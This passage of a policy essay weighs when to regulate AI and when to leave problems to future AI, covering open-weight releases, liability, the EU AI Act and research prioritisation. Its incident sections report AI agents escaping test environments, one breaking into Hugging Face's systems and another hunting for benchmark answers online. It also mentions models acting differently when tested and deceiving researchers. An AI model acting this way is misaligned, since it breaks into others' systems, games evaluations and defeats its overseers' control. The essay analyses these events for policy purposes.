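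The standard is also relative. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If those models improve, the same reasoning will allow a more dangerous open model next year. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Moonshot could do this only before it released K3.1 Pro. It can train a cleaner successor, but it cannot remove anything from the copies people already have. The removal also may not last. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to make open models resist harmful retraining, so a skilled user could probably teach the model some of what Moonshot left out.

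Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro available on its own servers from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) confirms that it published them on 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could still monitor how people used the model, block users or change its safeguards. A longer gap would have given outside testers more time and kept those options available for longer.

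Publishing weights is thus like clearing the forest, and the argument for waiting supports delaying publication, not the safeguard. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years, and a delay would postpone that help. But most of those defenders could use the hosted version for a few more weeks.

### Chips, liability and limits on use

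Verification features in chips would let an inspector confirm where a chip is, or roughly how much computing it has done. Governments might want these features for enforcing export rules or checking compliance with a future agreement on training large models. A location check may need only new software, but a feature in the hardware has to go through chip design, testing and manufacturing.

Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires old chips. If every new chip has the feature from today, half of all computing power will have it in a year and seven-eighths in three years. This makes chips much easier to change than buildings or power stations. But starting two years later would leave four times as much computing power without the feature until those chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

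A rushed feature could also be worse than none, because a flaw in it might let an attacker disable the chips. Nobody knows yet whether governments will reach an agreement that needs checking. It therefore makes sense to fund design and testing now but wait to require the feature.

Liability rules should be set early, even though courts apply them after the harm, because they prevent harm only if companies expect to be held liable while they are still deciding how careful to be. These rules can take years to put in place. The European Commission proposed a new product liability law covering software in 2022, the EU adopted it in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

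Dickinson and Frazier are right that courts can learn from each case and that lawsuits bring out facts. But it is hard to show who caused a harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility may be spread among the developer, the company that built the application and the user, and that much of the relevant information is not public. Liability therefore works better if record-keeping rules come first. One of the 15 measures from Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

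Badly placed liability can also discourage innovation. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), an opinion piece, cites a study by Galasso and Luo of companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. When the suppliers faced a surge in liability risk, innovation in implants fell sharply. A legislature could establish early that developers owe a duty of care and leave courts to decide what that duty requires in each case. This arrangement is not enough for harms that cost more than a company can pay.

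The case for waiting is strongest for limits on particular uses. A rule about AI in hiring or teaching depends on how people behave with the AI, and laboratory tests are a poor guide to that. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, it can usually change the product within weeks. Lawmakers can also start with the users most at risk, as California did in 2025. Its law on companion chatbots requires extra protection for minors and a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

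The main exception arises when the third condition fails, because no later rule can undo a death. The first condition can also fail if hospitals or schools come to depend on a system, or if its makers become powerful enough to block a rule, as Callander fears. A government that defers a limit should therefore track how many people could still do without the system.

### The American moratorium and what followed

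In June 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a provision to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A later version shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. Supporters feared that companies would otherwise face fifty different sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The moratorium would have been a poor way to keep options open. States would have lost their authority for years, whatever they learned in the meantime, whereas Rinehart's regulator keeps its authority until it needs to use it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it was unlikely to replace the state rules quickly or to repeal the ban. Leicht doubts most early regulation but opposed the moratorium because governments might suddenly need to act.

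After the vote, the states moved fairly cautiously. California passed SB 53 that September, and New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025. Both mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Also that December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that advanced AI development in the United States was still "almost entirely unregulated", and that the burden of conflicting state rules was almost purely hypothetical.

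California's experience somewhat supports waiting. A year after the veto of SB 1047, the state passed a lighter law that applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The new law still relies on a computing power threshold, the feature that critics expected to become outdated soonest, but it requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

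### Early law in Europe

The EU acted earlier and more broadly, but part of its law proved premature. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The technical standards describing how to comply were not ready, so the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early for little benefit, as had the New Zealand building owners who complied promptly.

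The Act's powers over general-purpose models did start on time. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Leicht described these powers as a last-minute addition, and they soon became the most useful part of the Act because officials needed a law that already existed, even if its drafters had not foreseen the case.

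### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR published an investigation in August. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It was close to what people who favour waiting say they are waiting for, a real and well-documented incident that did much less harm than a catastrophe would.

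The warning led to some action, but slowly. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. That month, Anthropic explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month.

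Both sides of the dispute can find support here. California could sue under laws it already had, as Rinehart and Dickinson and Frazier would expect. Winter and Bullock found it unclear which "generally applicable" laws the moratorium's final version would have exempted, so the moratorium might have complicated such a case. The Commission could use powers that European lawmakers had created two years before anyone needed them, though those powers had not yet taken effect when the break-ins happened.

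The problem recurred with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, as Constantin reports. Its weights were already public. The developer of a closed model can cut off its agents' internet access in a day, but nobody can do that for every copy of an open model.

A gap in the law may also hinder the European investigations. The AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover such testing. The EU took three years to pass the Act but less than nine months to postpone its high-risk duties, so a quick amendment is possible. But many companies wanted that postponement,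 and AI developers would have good reason to oppose this amendment.

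## Leaving problems to more capable AI

Most people who want to put off an AI law expect lawmakers to write it later. Some researchers would leave whole problems to AI itself, because they expect later systems to do far more and better research than people can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts this argument for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand makes a difference only until it does, because AI's discoveries will then far exceed the chemist's.

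Suppose people have put 10 years of work into a question, and the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total work done. If AI later adds the equivalent of 1,000 years, an extra human year now is worth about a hundredth of what it would be worth without AI. But that counts only what the year adds to later knowledge, not the benefit of having an answer sooner. If a disease kills 1,000 people a year, a chemist who finds the cure five years before AI would have found it saves 5,000 lives.

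### Two old problems in mathematics

The argument works well for some mathematics. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another on a problem about overlapping sets in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to both problems, as Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

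The Hirsch problem is about walking along the edges of a solid from one corner to another. On a cube, the walk never needs more than three edges, which is the number of faces (6) minus the number of dimensions (3). Hirsch asked whether that formula is always enough, including in higher dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5% more edges than the formula gives. His result left open whether the number of edges needed could grow faster than any polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, and the AI proved that it can.

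The answer matters because the textbook version of the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan within a set of limits, moves along such edges. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) explains that this version therefore cannot always be fast. But the smallest shape in the proof apparently has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real software uses tricks that the textbook leaves out. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that one of those tricks keeps the method fast. The AI's result makes their work more interesting because it shows that the trick is a real improvement.

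OpenAI also released an algorithm for the same kind of planning problem. Its number of steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. Mathematicians had wanted such an algorithm for decades, but industry already had methods that worked well.

All four conditions for deferral held here. The problems did not get harder over time, a much better solver became available, hardly anyone suffered for lack of the proofs, and OpenAI had good reason to show what its model could do. Mathematicians lost only the years they could have spent building on the answers. The Hirsch result was also easy to trust. Huiberts believed it without reading the proof because Lean, a proof-checking program, had accepted it.

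### When an hour of work is worth most

Long before AI could do research, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He described people as "nearsighted" about such dangers, because the further off one is, the less they can tell about its form or how to prevent it. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI mattered more or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

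Three kinds of work are worth more when done early. The first, which Ord calls *course-setting*, is finding out that a whole effort is heading the wrong way and correcting it. The second is self-improvement, such as training, because people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. The third is growth. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

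Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end does not help much. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, since examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

The balance depends on how much time is left. In 2014, Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so 25 to 35 years seemed to remain. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour spent building it becomes about 100 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five. Anyone who expects transformative AI by 2031 therefore has much less reason to recruit first and research later, and can also see the problem more clearly than Ord could.

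In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI able to match people generally could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an explosion of progress. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. On that view, some people should do work that pays off in three years and others work that pays off in twenty.

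### Problems that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They consider the objection that people should work only on aligning AI with its developers' intentions, and leave everything else to an aligned *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. They reply that there are several kinds of exception.

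Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. Systems that can distort public debate may exist before systems that can help govern it. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. Sometimes people can delay the problem as well as the remedy. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to other stars for now, which would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to divide up space.

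Precedents are another exception. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and say that the last significant one went almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Through ordinary lock-in, a poor new agreement could last just as long.

Time lags are another reason not to defer some problems. Negotiating a treaty or creating an institution can take years, and superintelligence might not speed it up much, since people still have to agree. Officials need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Politicians and chief executives also typically stay in their jobs for years. A US president elected in 2028 would serve until January 2033, so voters who want a careful person in office during a sudden change have to choose one before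 it starts.

Early work can also affect how soon AI can help with a problem, who can use it and how it behaves. Researchers who collect good data and define questions precisely could make AI useful on a problem a few months sooner. If technology is advancing at ten times its usual speed, three months is equivalent to two and a half years of ordinary progress. Governments can change who has access. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Developers can influence whether an AI adviser flatters a politician and assists with any scheme, or challenges bad ideas and refuses to help with a power grab.

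They would mostly leave nanotechnology and technologies for reshaping people's preferences until later, though they still want a few people to develop expertise in them.

### A sure fifth or a chance of everything

Another exception is agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both would gain, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. The two countries would have to agree before either one wins, because the winner would have no reason to agree to share.

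Both options give an average share of 20%, so the argument depends on how much a country values each increase in its share. Suppose a share s is worth √s to the country, so that each equal increase matters less than the one before. The sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. The table gives the sure share that would be worth as much as the gamble for three ways of valuing shares.

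| Value of a share s | Attitude | Sure share worth as much as a 20% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| √s | Extra power matters less and less | 4% |
| s | Every part matters equally | 20% |
| s² | Extra power matters more and more | 45% |

Most governments probably fit the first row, since their citizens could live extremely well on a fifth of everything. A movement that wants to fill the universe with as many happy beings as possible is closer to the second row. A ruler who regards any surviving rival as a defeat belongs in the third and would refuse the deal.

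The agreement also depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. With the √s attitude, a side that gives itself a chance p of winning will accept any sure share above p². In an even race, each side will therefore accept anything over 25%, so many divisions would satisfy both. If one side has a 90% chance, it will insist on 81%, leaving the other at most 19%. A bargain is still possible as one side pulls ahead, but the terms gradually get worse for the side that is behind. If both sides are overconfident and each gives itself a 75% chance, each will demand more than 56%, and no division can satisfy them both.

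Even if the countries strike a good bargain, the winner will later want to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might enforce treaties, for instance by controlling automated armies in a way both sides could verify. If that technology arrives only after one side is clearly ahead, it will be too late to secure the bargain. Until it arrives, the countries would need another way to bind themselves.

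### Which questions to postpone

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post by Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (23 February 2026), takes the same reasoning further and applies it to the authors' own field, AI strategy research. It argues that because researchers have more questions than they can answer, and AI will eventually give them vastly more capacity, they should concentrate on decisions people must make before then. For concreteness, the authors define this early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will take about five years, but perhaps as few as 1.5 or as many as 15.

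Vaintrob and colleagues would assume by default that questions about later stages can wait, and make exceptions only for a specific reason. They would postpone many questions about aligning a very strong superintelligence, along with laws for living alongside such systems, ways of dividing up galaxies, and the details of how companies should respond when an AI describes its own welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse's sceptic would at least work on alignment now. Vaintrob and colleagues would still study how to align earlier systems, partly because people will need those systems' help with later ones. They would also study near-term threats to checks and balances, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. Even for a postponed question, they recommend a low-effort first attempt in case they are wrong about the timing.

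Ord replied that the argument is a reason to do less work on later problems, but not to exclude them. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question in time, and it otherwise adds little, then working on that question now is worth about half as much as it would be without AI. One research project can easily be more than twice as good as another, so a good project on a later problem may still be the better choice. If the chance is 90%, working on the question now is worth about a tenth as much as it would be without AI, which is a much stronger reason to work on something else.

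Ord also calculated how a whole field should divide its effort. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total already done, the effort on each question should be proportional to the chance that AI will not take it over. For example, if two questions are equally important, and AI is 90% likely to take over the first but certain not to take over the second, a field of eleven researchers should put one on the first and ten on the second. If AI is only 50% likely to take over the first, the second should get twice as much effort as the first.

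Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but thought a chance above 90% was often reasonable. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that their successors would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the moon. He also pointed out that early work matters mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so researchers should plan specifically for that case. Making the help more likely might be better still. Ord still doubted that many questions reach 90%, because outsiders may not get access to the best systems, people may need the answers sooner than expected, and AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

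Other replies to *Which questions can't we punt?* pointed out that some work needs more than thought. Monitoring for new diseases requires equipment and staff, for example, and building a political coalition takes time. One commenter agreed that detailed questions about AI welfare could wait, but wanted people to start establishing good norms that take little effort before bad ones took hold. Doing some of the work now would also teach people what a good answer looks like, just as employers find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do.

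### How long an early choice could last

The exceptions would matter more if AI could make early choices last much longer than a railway gauge or a constitution. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do whatever human minds can do would make this technically possible. They argue that people could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any values and build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

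Exact copying is part of the reason. Suppose each bit in any stored copy of a one-gigabyte file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 8,000 errors in the first year. If someone keeps nine copies, compares them every year and corrects each bit by majority vote, the chance of a lasting error in a trillion years is about one in a million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, and it covers only decay. The institutions would still have to survive rivals who wanted to destroy all nine copies.

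In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) argues that events within our lifetimes could fairly easily have such effects. People might also reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", where each arrangement lasts long enough for its supporters to develop a more durable one. In a summary of the paper, he lists possible mechanisms, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He is "not very confident" that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to justify trying to steer them.

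Critics have objected to both the length and the direction of these effects. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about MacAskill's earlier work, predicts that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Lock-in may therefore not last forever, but a billion years is long enough for any decision we face. A commenter on MacAskill's summary argued that settlements around different stars would be too far apart to keep in touch, so their cultures would diverge. This objection works well against cultural dominance but less well against Finnveden and colleagues' argument, because every ship could carry the same AI and the same nine copies.

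The objection about direction matters more for what to do today. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that narrowing the range of possible futures need not make the future better or worse on average. For instance, immortal people might entrench their mistakes or live long enough to learn from them. Someone who doesn't know which is more likely has little reason to promote or prevent immortality, but does have reason to keep the decision reversible. Keeping it reversible can also go wrong. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* criticises MacAskill for wanting enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and an institution that strong could well lock in its own values.

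### Whether the help will be sound, and in time

AI can already answer some questions that groups of people failed to settle, as the two mathematical problems show. But people may be slow to notice when it starts to speed up research in general, because each advance can look modest on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for the start of this speed-up, such as AI doing 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour. Somebody would still have to measure that share and decide what to do when it reaches the agreed level.

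The speed-up will probably be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. The amount of useful work done on a problem that needs such experiments may grow by much less than a factor of 100.

Philosophical problems could be even harder. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a forum essay, agrees that people are unlikely to settle questions such as AI welfare within ten years, but doubts that AI will do so in time either. Developers can train a model to write better code because they can tell when code works, but they have no such test for philosophy. The essay notes that experts can see that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but may not be able to say whether he is better than Hume. AI would then speed up its own development before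 it could answer the questions people had left to it.

An answer also has to change what people do. According to the essay, most moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. The author concludes that pausing AI is the best response, but doubts that a pause is achievable or that people would use the time well. An aligned superintelligence might do more for wild animals than humans would, so a pause could delay that help as well as the danger.

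The hardest part may be knowing whether to trust an AI's help. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so one that does careful research in a trial may not do so once people rely on it.

Vaintrob and colleagues worry that early AI systems could bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop", and a deliberately deceptive model could do more harm. People can reduce the danger by giving AI questions whose answers they can verify, as Lean verified the Hirsch proof, and by working now on better ways to check answers to other questions.

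A plan to leave a problem to AI therefore works only if the help arrives in time, is sound, and reaches people who will use it. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the plan has a 51% chance of working. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 97%. But the three could succeed or fail together, because a government that prepares well for one will probably prepare for the others. The plan's chance could then be as high as 80%. Even at 80%, by Ord's rule, people should put a fifth as much work into the problem as into an equally important one that AI will never take over.
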